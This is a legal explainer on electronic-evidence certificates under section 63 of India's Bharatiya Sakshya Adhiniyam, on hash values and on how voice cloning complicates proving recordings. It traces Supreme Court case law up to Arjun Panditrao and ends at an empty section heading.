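# Electronic evidence certificates in Indian courts and the challenge of synthetic media

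## What a court needs to know about a recording

Electronic records such as phone recordings, chat messages, CCTV footage and bank ledgers now appear in almost every kind of case in Indian courts. A party who wants a court to consider a copy of such a record must usually file a signed certificate with it. Parliament introduced this rule in 2000, when it added section 65B to the Indian Evidence Act 1872, and kept it in section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023 (BSA), which replaced the 1872 Act. Under the BSA, the certificate has a set two-part form. The party signs Part A, an expert signs Part B, and both enter a hash value, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes.

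In May 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to this form by the Pune Bar Association, which had argued that requiring a hash value and an expert's signature burdened ordinary litigants too heavily. In the order, reproduced in Law Web's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge To S.63(4) BSA Mandating Hash Value Disclosure* (2026), the judges remark that artificial intelligence and deepfakes have made it harder to decide whether to admit an electronic record and how much weight to give it. They treat the new certificate as part of Parliament's response, but do not discuss how it would work when a voice has been fabricated.

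### The loan recording

In a hypothetical 2025 case, a lender sues a borrower for five lakh rupees (500,000) without a signed agreement. Her evidence is a 40-second clip from her phone in which a man's voice that sounds like the borrower's admits the debt. The borrower disputes both the claim and the clip.

A lender's recording of a borrower admitting a debt may be genuine and complete, genuine but cut, or cloned. In the first case, he called her, her phone recorded the call, and the file holds everything he said about the money. In the second, he said that he had taken five lakh from her, then that he had already returned three lakh of it to her brother, and she removed the second remark before anyone else heard the file. In the third, there was no call. Someone gave a voice-cloning program a sample of his speech, typed out the admission and saved the result on her phone. The three clips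 might sound alike over a laptop speaker in a courtroom.

### From relevance to weight

A recording must first be relevant. Section 3 of the BSA (the official text is India Code's *The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023* (2023)) lets a party give evidence only of the facts in dispute and of other facts that the Act makes relevant. That a person said certain words is itself a fact, and sections 15 to 19 let one side prove the other side's admissions against them. One illustration to section 6 concerns a disputed debt of ten thousand rupees. Somebody warns a would-be lender, in the alleged debtor's hearing, not to trust him because he already owes the money. The alleged debtor walks off without answering, and his silence is relevant. A clip in which the borrower admits the loan is clearly relevant in all three versions, because a judge tests relevance by asking what the clip would show if it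 were what the lender claims.

Admissibility is whether the court may consider an item at all, which is separate from whether the court believes it. It depends partly on whether the evidence is primary or secondary. Primary evidence is the document itself, and the BSA counts electronic records as documents. Secondary evidence is a copy, or some other proof of what the original contained. The lender offers the original if she hands up her phone, but a pen drive holds a copy, for which she needs the certificate. Under Section 57, however, an electronic record from proper custody is primary evidence "unless it is disputed", and the borrower disputes this one.

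Recordings must also pass their own test, which judges developed long before anyone could clone a voice. In *R.M. Malkani v. State of Maharashtra*, a phone-tapping case from the early 1970s, the Supreme Court of India held that a taped conversation is admissible if it is relevant, the voice is identified, and the party producing the tape proves it accurate by excluding the possibility that part of it was erased. The test is still good law, and Nagarathna (2025) applied it again for the Supreme Court in *Vibhor Garg versus Neha*. The legal news site Verdictum reports that the court also held that a recording does not become inadmissible because the speaker neither knew of it nor agreed to it. So the borrower cannot keep the recording out by objecting that nobody told him about it.

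A court treats a fact as proved when it believes the fact, or thinks it so probable that a prudent person would act on it. The BSA also has a middle category, "not proved", for a fact that the evidence neither establishes nor refutes. If the judge hears the clip and both parties and still cannot decide whose voice it is, the admission is not proved, and the lender cannot rely on it.

Weight is how far a court relies on evidence it has admitted, and a court may give an admitted item no weight at all. *State Of Bihar vs Radha Krishna Singh & Ors* (Fazalali, 1983) concerned rival claims to the estate of a maharaja who had died childless in 1893. The claimants relied on a register that a government clerk had compiled between 1810 and 1813. It was admissible as an official record, but the Supreme Court gave it next to no value as proof of descent because the clerk had not disclosed where he got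 his information. Similarly, in the Supreme Court of India's *H. Siddiqui (Dead) by Lrs. v. A. Ramalingam*, a man agreed under cross-examination that the signature on a photocopied power of attorney was his. The trial court thought this settled the matter, but the Supreme Court disagreed because he had admitted only the signature, not the document's contents.

Even the genuine loan clip could lose evidential weight this way, for instance if the borrower was only humouring an angry creditor to get her off the phone. Under section 25, an admission is not conclusive proof.

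### Integrity, authenticity and truth

When the Supreme Court upheld the certificate in May 2026, it explained that the hash value is meant to ensure a record's "authenticity and integrity". These two ideas are easy to confuse with each other and with truth. Integrity means that a file has not changed since a stated moment. Authenticity means that a record is what its producer says it is, for example a recording of this speaker saying these words on that day. Truth concerns the content, for example whether a speaker who admits a debt in fact owes the money.

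A recording can have integrity, authenticity or truth without the other two. If a forger clones a voice, locks the file away that night and brings it to court two years later, the file has integrity, though the speaker never said the words and they are false. Now suppose a tenant sends his landlord a voice note saying he is out of town when he is at home. The messaging app compresses the note, so the landlord's file no longer matches the one the tenant's phone first saved. The note is still authentic, because the tenant did say those words that day. Finally, a lender who really did lend money might fabricate a clip of the borrower admitting the loan, then trim it after sending a copy to her lawyer. The debt is real, but the recording is neither authentic nor intact. A judge who discovered this would be right to reject the clip, but could still find for her on the bank statements.

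Authenticity covers a recording's date as well as the voice on it. In a case before the Delhi High Court (2025), a defendant wanted to use audio files on a pen drive to test the plaintiff's truthfulness, and dated them to 10 March 2025, after the trial had begun. The judge left it to be decided at trial whether the files were genuine and whether they came from that day or earlier.

The older case law on tapes separates some of these ideas without naming them. Fazalali (1985), in *Ram Singh & Ors vs Col. Ram Singh*, set out six safeguards. The maker of the recording, or someone who knows the voice, must identify the speaker, and if the speaker denies the voice, the court requires very strict proof. The words must be audible, and the maker must prove the recording accurate. The party producing it must rule out every possibility of tampering. The statement must be relevant, and the cassette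 must have been sealed and kept in safe custody. Identification concerns authenticity, while tampering and custody mostly concern integrity. None of the six concerns whether the speaker was telling the truth, which is a matter of weight.

The tests for a recording's reliability were hard to apply even to a cassette. An official taped conversations about alleged booth capturing in a 1982 state election in Haryana and kept the tape himself. Two of the three judges thought the tape hazardous to rely on because of noise, erasures, loose custody and the speakers' denials. The third, Justice Varadarajan, saw no valid reason to doubt it and would have given it great weight.

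The loan clips are harder still. The cut clip contains only the borrower's own speech, but it is not the full account of what he told the lender that she presents it as. Section 33 of the BSA provides for as much of a conversation as the court needs to understand the part in evidence, but that helps only if the rest survives somewhere or somebody remembers it. Integrity depends on the starting moment. The cut clip has changed since the end of the call but not since the evening she finished editing it. The cloned clip may also be unchanged since the day someone made it, though it contains nothing from the borrower.

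### What synthetic media can do now

Synthetic media is audio, images or video that someone has generated or altered with AI, and a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes an experiment in which researchers used a commercial system to clone twelve people's voices from about a minute of speech each. Anyone who has exchanged voice notes with a borrower probably has that much of the borrower's speech.

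Listeners are poor at telling real speech from fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people heard one English clip at a time and marked it real or fake. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, which came from 138 different voice systems, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. They recognised real recordings as real 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7% in a similar test in 2021. At those rates, on an even mix of real and fake clips, a player who answers "fake" is right about two times in three. In the loan case, a judge relying on ear alone might accept the cloned clip, and might also reject the genuine one once the borrower has suggested that it is AI. The players were volunteers using their own headphones and speakers, and the study tested no Indian language, so the exact figures may not carry over. *Can You Tell It's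 AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners were correct only 37.5% of the time with scam-call scripts, but it had just 22 listeners and used generic AI voices rather than clones of particular people.

A witness who says "I know that voice" is matching a voice to a person, and studies differ on how often a clone passes as the real speaker. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners took clones for the real speaker around 80% of the time. *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026) found that listeners thought a clone and a real recording of the same speaker were two different people in 41% of responses. Differences in the cloning systems and the tasks may explain much of the gap. Even on Tang's figure, clones passed as the real speaker more often than not.

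Fabricated video has already turned up in court. In 2025, claimants without a lawyer filed two videos of a supposed witness in Mendones, a case in Alameda County, California. The judge, Victoria Kolakowski, noticed that the woman spoke in a monotone and did not pause where a person would, and struck out the action, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, from the US National Center for State Courts, attributes the discovery to obsolete technology and warns that later fakes will be less obvious. According to a report by 20 experts that CU Boulder (2025) summarises, new video generators have made lifelike false testimony remarkably easy to produce. That does not show how often people try it, and as late as June 2026 Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, noted that deepfakes had yet to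 truly reach the US federal courts.

Excluding a fake may not undo its effect. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which a deepfake video swayed even participants who had been warned that it was fake and believed the warning. Indian trials have no juries, so the judge who excludes a clip may well have heard it already.

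### Which Act applies

The BSA came into force on 1 July 2024 (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2024). Under section 170, any application, trial, inquiry, investigation, proceeding or appeal pending immediately before that date continues under the 1872 Act. The applicable Act therefore depends on when the case began, not when the recording was made. If the lender sues in 2025 on a clip from 2022, a copy needs a section 63 certificate, whereas section 65B governs a 2025 clip used in a suit she filed in 2023. The position is less clear for a trial that opened after July 2024 on an earlier investigation, because section 170 lists investigations and trials separately.

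The old Act is still in use. The Supreme Court's order in the Pune case mentions a matrimonial dispute from 2019 that the Madras High Court placed under the 1872 Act. In *Harjeet Singh Mehta versus Anil*, Abhyankar (2025) considered in July 2025 a criminal case from 2022 in which the accused objected that information from the postal department had no section 65B certificate. The judge left the objection for the stage when the parties lead their evidence. The BSA does not apply to affidavits or to proceedings before an arbitrator. The arbitration exclusion matters in lending, where contracts often send disputes to arbitration. The lender in the loan case has no contract and sued in 2025, so the BSA governs her clip.

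A program can now fabricate a borrower's speech from a minute of his voice. Can a signed certificate about an audio file help an Indian court decide whether he really spoke the words in it?

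## What the certificate states and what its hash value proves

The two people who sign a section 63 certificate vouch for a device and a file, but neither has to state that the borrower spoke the words in the clip. This omission comes partly from the section's wording, which British drafters wrote in the 1960s with mainframe computers in mind, and partly from the form that Parliament attached to the section in 2023.

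### Section 63 clause by clause

Section 63(1), in the official text on India Code, covers information from an electronic record that is printed on paper or copied to a disk, a memory chip or any other electronic medium. The Act calls the printout or copy "computer output". If four conditions hold, the law treats it as a document, admissible "without further proof or production of the original" as evidence of what the original contained and of any fact stated there that a witness could have proved directly.

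"Without further proof" most naturally means only that the lender need not bring her phone to court or call someone who compared the phone with the pen drive. She must still satisfy the *Malkani* test for recordings. She meets the requirement in the closing words about direct proof, because she could testify that she heard him admit the debt.

Section 63(2) sets out the four conditions. The device must have produced the output during a period when the person in lawful control of it regularly used it for a regular activity. Information of the same kind must have been regularly entered into the device in the ordinary course of that activity. The device must have been working properly at the time, or any fault must not have affected the record or its accuracy. The output must reproduce or be derived from the information entered.

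A phone in daily use easily meets most of these conditions, but the second is harder. If the lender's phone records all her calls automatically, call recordings are a kind of information that regularly goes into it. If she had never recorded anything before that evening, the condition holds only if the judge describes the kind of information more broadly, such as calls or audio. People who record one conversation because they expect a dispute are not doing so in the ordinary course.

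Records often pass through several machines, which section 63(3) treats as a single device. The subsection covers a standalone computer, a network and, in words new to the 2023 Act, processing "through an intermediary". For this purpose, a clip that went from a phone to a cloud backup and then to a laptop counts as having been on one device throughout.

Section 63(4) requires a party to submit the certificate with the record "at each instance" when she offers the record for admission. The certificate may do any of three things: identify the record and describe how it was produced, give particulars of the device, or address the four conditions. Two people sign it, one in charge of the device or the relevant activities and the other an expert. Each need only state matters "to the best of the knowledge and belief" of the signer. The lender hardly needs that allowance, because she was on the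 call, but it matters more to a bank officer certifying a ledger stored in a data centre in another city, or to an expert who never saw the phone make the recording.

Under section 63(4) of the BSA, a signed certificate is "evidence of any matter stated" in it. The opposing party can contradict the certificate, and the judge can disbelieve it. The section does not make the certificate "conclusive proof", which would bar evidence to the contrary. Nor does it say that the court "shall presume" the contents, which would require the court to regard them as proved until somebody disproved them.

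Nariman's 2020 Supreme Court judgment in *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal*, a case about a disputed state election, quotes the old section 65B in full. Section 63 keeps its four conditions nearly unchanged but covers a wider range of devices and media. Section 65B referred to paper and "optical or magnetic media", and the flash memory in a phone or pen drive is neither. It also required the first signatory to hold a "responsible official position", which poorly described people certifying their own phones. Section 63 requires only the person in charge. It also adds the expert, the fixed form, the hash value and a rule about when to file the certificate. Section 65B had no such rule, and litigants fought over the timing for years.

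### Wording that Britain had already repealed

Section 65B came, with small changes, from section 5 of the UK's *Civil Evidence Act 1968*. Justice V. Ramasubramanian, in an opinion concurring with Nariman's, called it "a poor reproduction" of the British text and pointed out that Britain had already repealed section 5, by an Act of 1995, when India enacted its version in 2000.

| | UK section 5 (1968) | Section 65B (2000) | Section 63 (2023) |
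|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings | Civil only | Any | Any |
| "Without further proof or production of the original" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who signs | Person in a responsible position | Person in a responsible official position | Person in charge, and an expert |
| Fixed form with hash value | No | No | Yes |
| Specific offence of certifying falsely | Yes, up to two years in prison | No | No |
| Specific guidance on weight | Yes | No | No |

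The repeal followed a 1993 report by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales. Ramasubramanian quotes the report at length. The commissioners thought the conditions suited the mainframes of the mid-1960s, which processed thousands of similar transactions in daily batches. They doubted that the conditions were a real safeguard against unreliable hardware or software, and noted that the conditions did nothing about a person entering inaccurate data. They also worried about shutting out documents from a "one off" piece of work, which is a fair description of the loan recording.

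The report also mentions growing concern over the capacity to "hack, corrupt, or alter information" undetectably. It says that section 5 gave no protection against this and concludes that "it is not possible to legislate protectively". The commissioners preferred to admit computer records like any other record and let the judge weigh them. In 1999, Parliament repealed the equivalent rule for criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

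The drawback of the British solution is that, without a certificate, courts presume a machine was working unless the opponent finds some evidence that it was not. The Law Commission asked in a later report how a defendant who knew nothing about the machine could do that, and answered that courts would demand very little of him. David Ormerod, whom it consulted, doubted that the presumption would apply at all where the computer evidence was central to the case. India's rule requires the party who holds the device to give information about it first. This helps the borrower, who has never handled the lender's phone, though how much it helps depends on how much the lender has to disclose.

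India also left out some protections that accompanied section 5 of the 1968 Act. That Act required judges to consider whether the information was recorded at the time of the events, and whether anyone who supplied it or operated the equipment had an incentive to misrepresent the facts. It also provided for rules of court under which a party had to give notice of computer evidence and name people concerned with it, whom the other side could then require to attend as witnesses. An Indian judge can still consider that the lender has five lakh rupees depending on the clip, but section 63 does not direct the judge to do so.

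### Lying in a certificate

Under the 1968 Act, a person who wilfully made a material false statement in a certificate faced up to two years in prison, a fine or both. Neither section 65B nor section 63 creates a similar offence, so a false certificate has to be prosecuted under India's general criminal code, now the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita 2023.

Section 234 of the code fits best. It punishes anyone who signs a certificate that the law requires, or that the law makes admissible as evidence of a fact, "knowing or believing" it to be false in a material point. Section 235 does the same for anyone who corruptly uses such a certificate as true. Both offences carry the punishment for false evidence. Under section 229, that is up to seven years in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees in a judicial proceeding, or up to three years and 5,000 rupees in any other case. On paper, someone who certifies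 falsely in India risks a heavier punishment than someone in Britain did.

An expert who signs without looking is a harder case. The British offence covered anyone who stated something he did not believe to be true, including a signer with no belief either way. Section 234 lacks those words, but sections 227 and 236 of the code have them. Section 227 defines false evidence and applies to people bound by an oath or by law to tell the truth, while section 236 covers false statements in declarations that a court may receive as evidence. Since section 63(4) makes the certificate evidence, and the form opens with a solemn affirmation, a prosecutor could probably use section 236 against a careless expert.

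The words "knowledge and belief" protect an honest mistake but not a lie. Under section 227, a person gives false evidence if he claims a belief he does not hold. In one illustration to the section, a man who knows Z's handwriting states in good faith that he believes a signature is Z's. The signature is not Z's, but the man has committed no offence because his statement about his own belief was true.

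If the lender made the clip with a voice-cloning program, the code applies to her even without a certificate. Section 228 covers making an electronic record that contains a false statement, intending it to mislead a court. One of its illustrations is a forger who imitates another person's handwriting in a letter and plants it for the police to find. It is less clear whether the section covers the cut clip, since the borrower did say every word in it. None of these offences can be punished unless somebody discovers them, and the threat of seven years in prison does little to deter a forger who doesn't expect to be caught.

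### The form, filled in for the loan recording

The Schedule to the BSA prints the certificate in full. Here is how the lender and her expert might complete it, with invented details.

| Field | Part A, signed by the lender | Part B, signed by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Name, parent or spouse, address or workplace | The same for the expert, with designation |
| Source (tick one) | Mobile | Mobile |
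| Make, model, colour, serial number | Black handset, details from the settings menu | The same handset |
| IMEI or other identifier | The phone's 15-digit IMEI | The same number |
| Other relevant information | "Call recording, 40 seconds" | Blank |
| Lawful control, regular use, proper working | Printed paragraph, already worded | No such field |
| Relationship to the device (tick) | Owned | No such field |
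| Hash value | 64 characters | The same 64 characters |
| Algorithm (tick) | SHA256 | SHA256 |
| Enclosure | Hash report | Hash report |
| Sign-off | Signature, date, time, place | Signature, date, time, place |

The paragraph in Part A about control and proper working is supposed to contain the four conditions. The lender writes none of it, and its wording is the same for every litigant in India. She affirms that the device was under lawful control, that it was working properly, and that relevant information went into it "during the ordinary course of business". She has no business, and the phrase also fits badly with section 63(2), which refers only to the ordinary course of an activity. The paragraph omits the fourth condition, that the output reproduces what went into the device, unless her statement that she took the record from the phone is meant to cover it.

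The form has no field for describing how she made the copy either, although this is one of the things section 63(4) provides for in a certificate. A careful signer could write under "other relevant information" that she connected the phone to a laptop by cable, copied the file without opening it in an editor, and wrote it to a new pen drive, but the form still looks complete if that line is left empty.

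In Part B, which is shorter, the expert affirms that the record came from the device described and that its hash value is the one written down. Any competent computer user could supply this information. The expert does not have to state whether anyone edited the file, whether the audio shows signs of being AI-generated, whether the voice belongs to the borrower, or whether the phone was working. A judge who had not read the form closely might assume from the expert's signature that the expert had examined the recording.

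The statement in Part B that the record came from the device does need care. An expert who made the copy or watched it being made can affirm this from his own knowledge. If the lender instead gives him a pen drive and her phone's IMEI number, he is relying on her word for where the record came from.

In the statement of reasons attached to the Act, the government described "giving matching hash value of original record" as a way to prove a copy. That implies hashing both the original file on the phone and the copy on the pen drive, then comparing the results. The certificate form has one blank for the "HASH value/s" of the record and does not require a comparison. Signers can enter both values, and probably should.

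### How a hash works

A digital file is a long row of zeros and ones. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Supplement hashes* (2018) describes a hash algorithm as a fixed set of instructions that turns any such row into a much shorter one of set length. A 40-second clip and a feature film produce outputs of the same length. MD5, the oldest algorithm on the Indian form, gives 128 bits, SHA-1 gives 160 and SHA-256 gives 256. Programs usually print these as 32, 40 or 64 characters in base sixteen.

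SHA-256 processes a file in blocks of 512 bits. It starts from a fixed 256-bit value, scrambles the first block into it over 64 steps, and carries the result forward to the next block, so the final value depends on the whole file. A tiny change anywhere in the file spreads through the whole output. The SHA-256 value of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a final full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25, and the remaining 56 characters change just as thoroughly.

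Other files must have the same hash value as the loan recording, because there are far more possible files than possible values. The hash is still secure because such a file is so hard to find. With a sound algorithm, nobody can work backwards from a value to a file, so the only method is to try files until one matches. For SHA-256, each attempt has a one in 2^256 chance of success, or about one in 10^77.

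A matching hash value is therefore very good evidence that two files are identical, bit for bit. A mismatch is equally good evidence that they differ, but it does not show where, or whether the difference matters. The value depends on the stored data rather than the sound, so if the lender types a title into the audio file's label, the value changes even though the recording sounds the same. If she renames the file, the value stays the same because the name is not part of the file's contents.

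### When the protection starts

*Position on the Use of MD5 and SHA1 Hash Algorithms*, version 1.0, which the American digital evidence working group SWGDE approved in 2019, warns that a hash protects a file only from the moment someone computes it, and only if they store the value securely. It recommends hashing as early as possible during collection. The cut version of the loan recording illustrates this, with invented dates.

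| Date | What happens | What a hash can show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025, 7.10 pm | The borrower calls and the phone saves the whole conversation | Nothing, as nobody has computed one |
| 3 March, 10 pm | The lender removes his remark about repaying three lakh and saves a 40-second clip | Nothing |
| 20 June | She sends the clip to her lawyer through a messaging app, which compresses it | The lawyer's file and hers would give different values |
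| 12 August | She and the expert hash the clip on her phone and sign the certificate | Protection starts |
| 13 August | The lawyer files a pen drive with a direct copy from the phone | The copy matches the certificate |
| 9 February 2026 | A laboratory hashes the file on the pen drive | The clip has not changed since 12 August |

The laboratory's result is correct, and it is useful if the borrower alleges that someone swapped the file after it reached the court. It doesn't rule out changes made in the five months before the certificate, which include the evening when the lender removed the sentence that would have reduced her claim. SWGDE says of evidence generally that if examiners have stored the hash properly, the way to manipulate a file undetected is to do it before they hash it.

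The only date on the Indian form is the date of signing. Neither signer has to state when the recording was made or first hashed. So a judge cannot tell from the completed form whether the hash can be used to detect any change made since the recording, or only changes made since a lawyer drafted the claim.

If an honest lender computed the hash value of the full recording within minutes of the call and sent it to her brother, she could later show that her file had not changed since that evening. Sending the value would not expose the conversation, since nobody can rebuild a recording from its hash. But she would need to think of it at the time, and very few people do. The police and banks, who handle evidence routinely, are much better placed to hash early than individuals in a private loan dispute.

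The June entry in the table shows the opposite problem, a mismatch without any tampering. Like the tenant's voice note to his landlord, the clip comes out of the app as a different file with a different hash value. If the lawyer had put the messaging app's version on the pen drive while the certificate gave the hash value of the phone's version, the laboratory would report in February that the file did not match, and the borrower's counsel would allege tampering. Someone would then have to explain that the app had changed the file, and preferably prove it by running the phone's file through the same app.

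The remedy is to certify the file that goes to court. If only the lawyer's version survives because the lender has lost her phone, the certificate should name the device that holds it and give that version's hash value. The certificate then proves the file's integrity from the date of signing, but not that the file matches what the phone first saved. Section 63(1) also covers printouts, but a program can only hash a file, so for a printed chat the signers have to hash the export or screenshot from which it was printed.

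### MD5, SHA-1 and what a collision means

The form offers tick boxes for SHA1, SHA256, MD5 and any other "legally acceptable standard", a term the Act does not define. Cryptographers have broken SHA1 and MD5 in the sense that they can create two different files with the same hash value, a weakness that a lawyer could easily overstate in court.

A collision occurs when two different files have the same hash value. In 2004, researchers showed that they could deliberately produce collisions in MD5. *Security and Privacy Management of IoT Using Quantum Computing* (2025) reports that Google and the Dutch research institute CWI Amsterdam produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash value in 2017. The US standards agency, NIST (2022), recommends that federal agencies stop using SHA-1 for all purposes as soon as possible, and has set itself a deadline of the end of 2030 to withdraw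 the algorithm.

SHA-256 is much more secure. Attacks on it work against shortened versions with fewer than the full 64 steps. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest advance, an attack on a 39-step version. It would take about 2^99 units of work per collision, far too many to carry out. The longest version for which anyone has a pair of colliding files has 36 steps. Porechna and colleagues write that the full algorithm keeps "a substantial security margin".

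Making a collision, meaning any two files with the same hash value, is easier than matching a file that already exists, because the person making it can choose both files. Similarly, in a room of 23 people the odds are slightly better than even that two of them share a birthday, but it takes about 253 people to get even odds that someone shares yours. *The Birthday Problem and the Birthday Person Problem* (2026) gives about 1.8 × 10^19 as the number of attempts needed to find an MD5 collision by chance. The known attacks succeed by exploiting flaws in the algorithm.

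Nobody can do the second task in practice, even for MD5. Cryptographers do have theoretical attacks, so SWGDE's 2019 paper is not quite right to say that none exist. *Public Key Infrastructure based on Authentication of Media Attestments* (2013) mentions one that cuts the work for MD5 from 2^128 operations to 2^123.4. Even then, a billion machines, each performing a billion operations a second, would need over 400 billion years. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a better attack on MD5, which is also theoretical.

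The borrower therefore cannot discredit the loan recording just by objecting that MD5 is broken and the file on the pen drive could be anything. If the phone saved an ordinary recording and someone hashed it, nobody can currently make a different clip with the same MD5 value. But a lender who controlled the files before hashing could prepare a full version and a cut version together, adding meaningless data to each until their MD5 values matched. She could let an examiner inspect and hash the full version, then file the cut one, and its hash would match the value on the certificate.

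A lender whose expert does not have to listen to the clip has little reason to make a harmless file and a cut file with the same MD5 value, since she could simply hand him the cut version. The trick is useful only where someone trustworthy has first examined the harmless file, for instance where a laboratory has reported that it is complete. Then an MD5 match between the laboratory's file and the court's file does not prove that the files are identical, but a SHA-256 match does.

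SWGDE takes a similar position on forensic work generally. It accepts MD5 and SHA-1 for checking that a file has not changed, provided the examiner records the value securely, but urges everyone to move to the newer algorithms. Indian litigants have even less reason to delay, because the form offers both MD5 and SHA-256 as tick boxes and free programs compute either quickly.

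## How the certificate became compulsory and when it is excused

The 1872 Act already had rules about copies when Parliament added section 65B in 2000. Under its sections 63 and 65 (not to be confused with section 63 of the BSA), a party could prove a document with a copy if, for example, the original was lost or too awkward to move. Section 65B described a certificate for electronic records but did not say whether a party without one could still prove a copy in another way. The Supreme Court ruled one way on this question in 2005 and the opposite way in 2014, and it continued to contradict itself until 2020.

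### From optional to compulsory

*State v. Navjot Sandhu* (2005) arose from the attack on India's Parliament in December 2001. Investigators had linked the dead attackers to the planners through mobile phone records, which the prosecution proved with printouts from the phone companies. Company officials had certified the printouts, but possibly not with all the details that section 65B(4) lists. The two judges thought this did not matter. The original records were on huge servers that nobody could bring to court, and the ordinary rules on evidence allow copies in such cases. The judges saw nothing in section 65B to stop a party from using those rules instead, and they held that a witness who could recognise the certifying officer's signature was enough to prove the printouts.

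Three judges overruled this in *Anvar P.V. v. P.K. Basheer* (2014). Anvar had challenged Basheer's election to the Kerala assembly, alleging corrupt practice in campaign songs, announcements and speeches. His evidence was a set of CDs made on a computer from material recorded on other devices, and he filed no certificate with them.

The Court excluded the CDs, so the allegation failed. In *Arjun Panditrao*, Nariman quotes the judgment at length, including two reasons for the decision. First, section 65B opens by overriding the rest of the Act, and a special rule prevails over a general one, so the judges treated sections 65A and 65B as a "complete code" for copies of electronic records. Second, electronic records are easier than others to tamper with or cut, and the judges feared that a trial based on them without safeguards could end in a "travesty of justice".

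Under *Anvar*, a court can consider whether an electronic record is genuine only after a party has filed the certificate. If necessary, it can then get help from an Examiner of Electronic Evidence, a body that the government designates by notification to give expert opinions. Justice Ramasubramanian, concurring in *Arjun Panditrao*, compared the rule to an outer check post that can turn evidence back at the border without any enquiry.

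### Three cases that pulled the other way

The first contradiction came four months later, in *Tomaso Bruno v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2015). Two Italians were appealing against their conviction for murdering a travelling companion in a Varanasi hotel. A prosecution witness said he had watched the CCTV recording of that night and found nothing substantial in it, but the prosecution never produced the footage. The Court acquitted the two men, partly because of this omission. Its three judges also remarked that a party could prove a copy under the ordinary rules, citing *Navjot Sandhu* but mentioning neither *Anvar* nor section 65B(4). The remark did not affect the result, because no footage was in evidence.

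*Sonu v. State of Haryana* (2017) kept the rule but limited when a party can invoke it. The accused in a kidnapping and murder case argued on appeal that the prosecution had proved call records without a certificate. The two judges held that the accused could not raise the point at that stage, because the prosecution could have cured the defect if anyone had objected when the trial court marked the records (gave them an exhibit number). The judges were also uneasy about the many trials between 2005 and 2014 in which prosecutors had followed *Navjot Sandhu*, and they left that problem to a larger bench.

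Suppose the lender in the loan case files her pen drive without a certificate, and the borrower's lawyer does not object when it becomes an exhibit. Under the *Sonu* test, the borrower has probably lost the right to object later. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an uncertified copy is inadmissible, because failing to object does not normally make inadmissible evidence admissible. Nariman later quoted the test without disapproval and did not discuss this difficulty.

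The most direct challenge was *Shafhi Mohammad v. State of Himachal Pradesh* (2018), which began as a question about whether police should film crime scenes. The two judges were concerned about people who hold a genuine recording from someone else's device. Such people cannot certify the device, and the judges thought that excluding their evidence would be a "denial of justice". They therefore called the certificate procedural, required it only from a party who controls the device, and allowed courts to relax that requirement "wherever interest of justice so justifies". But a two-judge bench cannot overrule a three-judge bench, so trial judges had to choose between a binding decision and a newer, more lenient one.

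### An election decided by 296 votes

Arjun Khotkar won the Jalna seat in the 2014 Maharashtra state election with 45,078 votes to Kailash Gorantyal's 44,782. Gorantyal and a voter named Vijay Chaudhary asked the Bombay High Court to set the result aside. Candidates had to hand in their nomination papers by 3 pm on 27 September, and the challengers said Khotkar had presented two of his forms at 3.53 pm. Election staff had cameras running inside and outside the returning officer's room, so the recordings should have shown when he presented them.

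In March 2016 the High Court ordered the Election Commission to produce the original video with the "necessary certificates". The officials sent discs and a signed note that did little more than confirm that these were the discs on their file. The challengers asked for a proper certificate in August 2016, and the officials replied that they could not give one while the matter was before a court, although the court had ordered it. Another request in July 2017 failed. In August 2017 the challengers wrote to the Chief Election Commissioner in New Delhi, who did not answer.

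The High Court judge concluded that the officials were covering up for a candidate whose party was allied with the government, and accepted the returning officer's testimony in place of a certificate. Under cross-examination, she had agreed that her office regularly used the cameras, that nobody had complained about how they worked, and that her office collected discs of the recordings every day. The judge considered this "something more" than a certificate because it covered the same points on oath and came from the official who should have signed one. On this theory of "substantial compliance", the judge relied on the video and declared the election void in November 2017.

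Khotkar appealed, and the Supreme Court stayed the judgment. In July 2019 two judges found that *Anvar* and *Shafhi Mohammad* conflicted and referred the question to a bench of three. That bench ruled in July 2020, eight months after the assembly's term had ended.

Writing for that bench, Nariman held that *Anvar* was correct and the certificate is a "condition precedent" to admitting a copy. He overruled *Shafhi Mohammad* and the remark in *Tomaso Bruno*, the latter as *per incuriam*, meaning that the judges had overlooked an authority that bound them. He also rejected the High Court's theory of substantial compliance, relying on *Taylor v. Taylor*, an 1876 English case that Indian courts cite for the principle that when a statute prescribes one way of doing something, it must be done that way or not at all. He reasoned that section 65B(4) would be pointless if testimony could replace the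 certificate.

Nariman also read "any" in section 65B(4) as "all", so a certificate must identify the record and describe how it was produced, give particulars of the device, and deal with the conditions about its use. Section 63 of the BSA repeats the word "any", so a description of the copying may well be compulsory, although the new form does not ask for one. Nariman was less strict about signing, and allowed any of several people responsible for the device or the activity to sign, even long after the device produced the record.

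Courts still apply the ruling on oral evidence strictly. Law Web (2026) warns lawyers that even a nodal officer, the phone company employee who handles such requests, cannot replace the certificate by testifying in person. In June 2026 the Madhya Pradesh High Court held in *Mangilal v. Nandkishore Sharma* that a party's assertion that the electronic evidence had not been edited or modified could not take the place of a certificate (Pahwa, 2026). The outcome follows from *Arjun Panditrao*, but it is a little odd. The judges in *Anvar* were worried about editing, yet the four statutory conditions concern the machine and its regular use and do not mention editing.

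### When the law excuses a missing certificate

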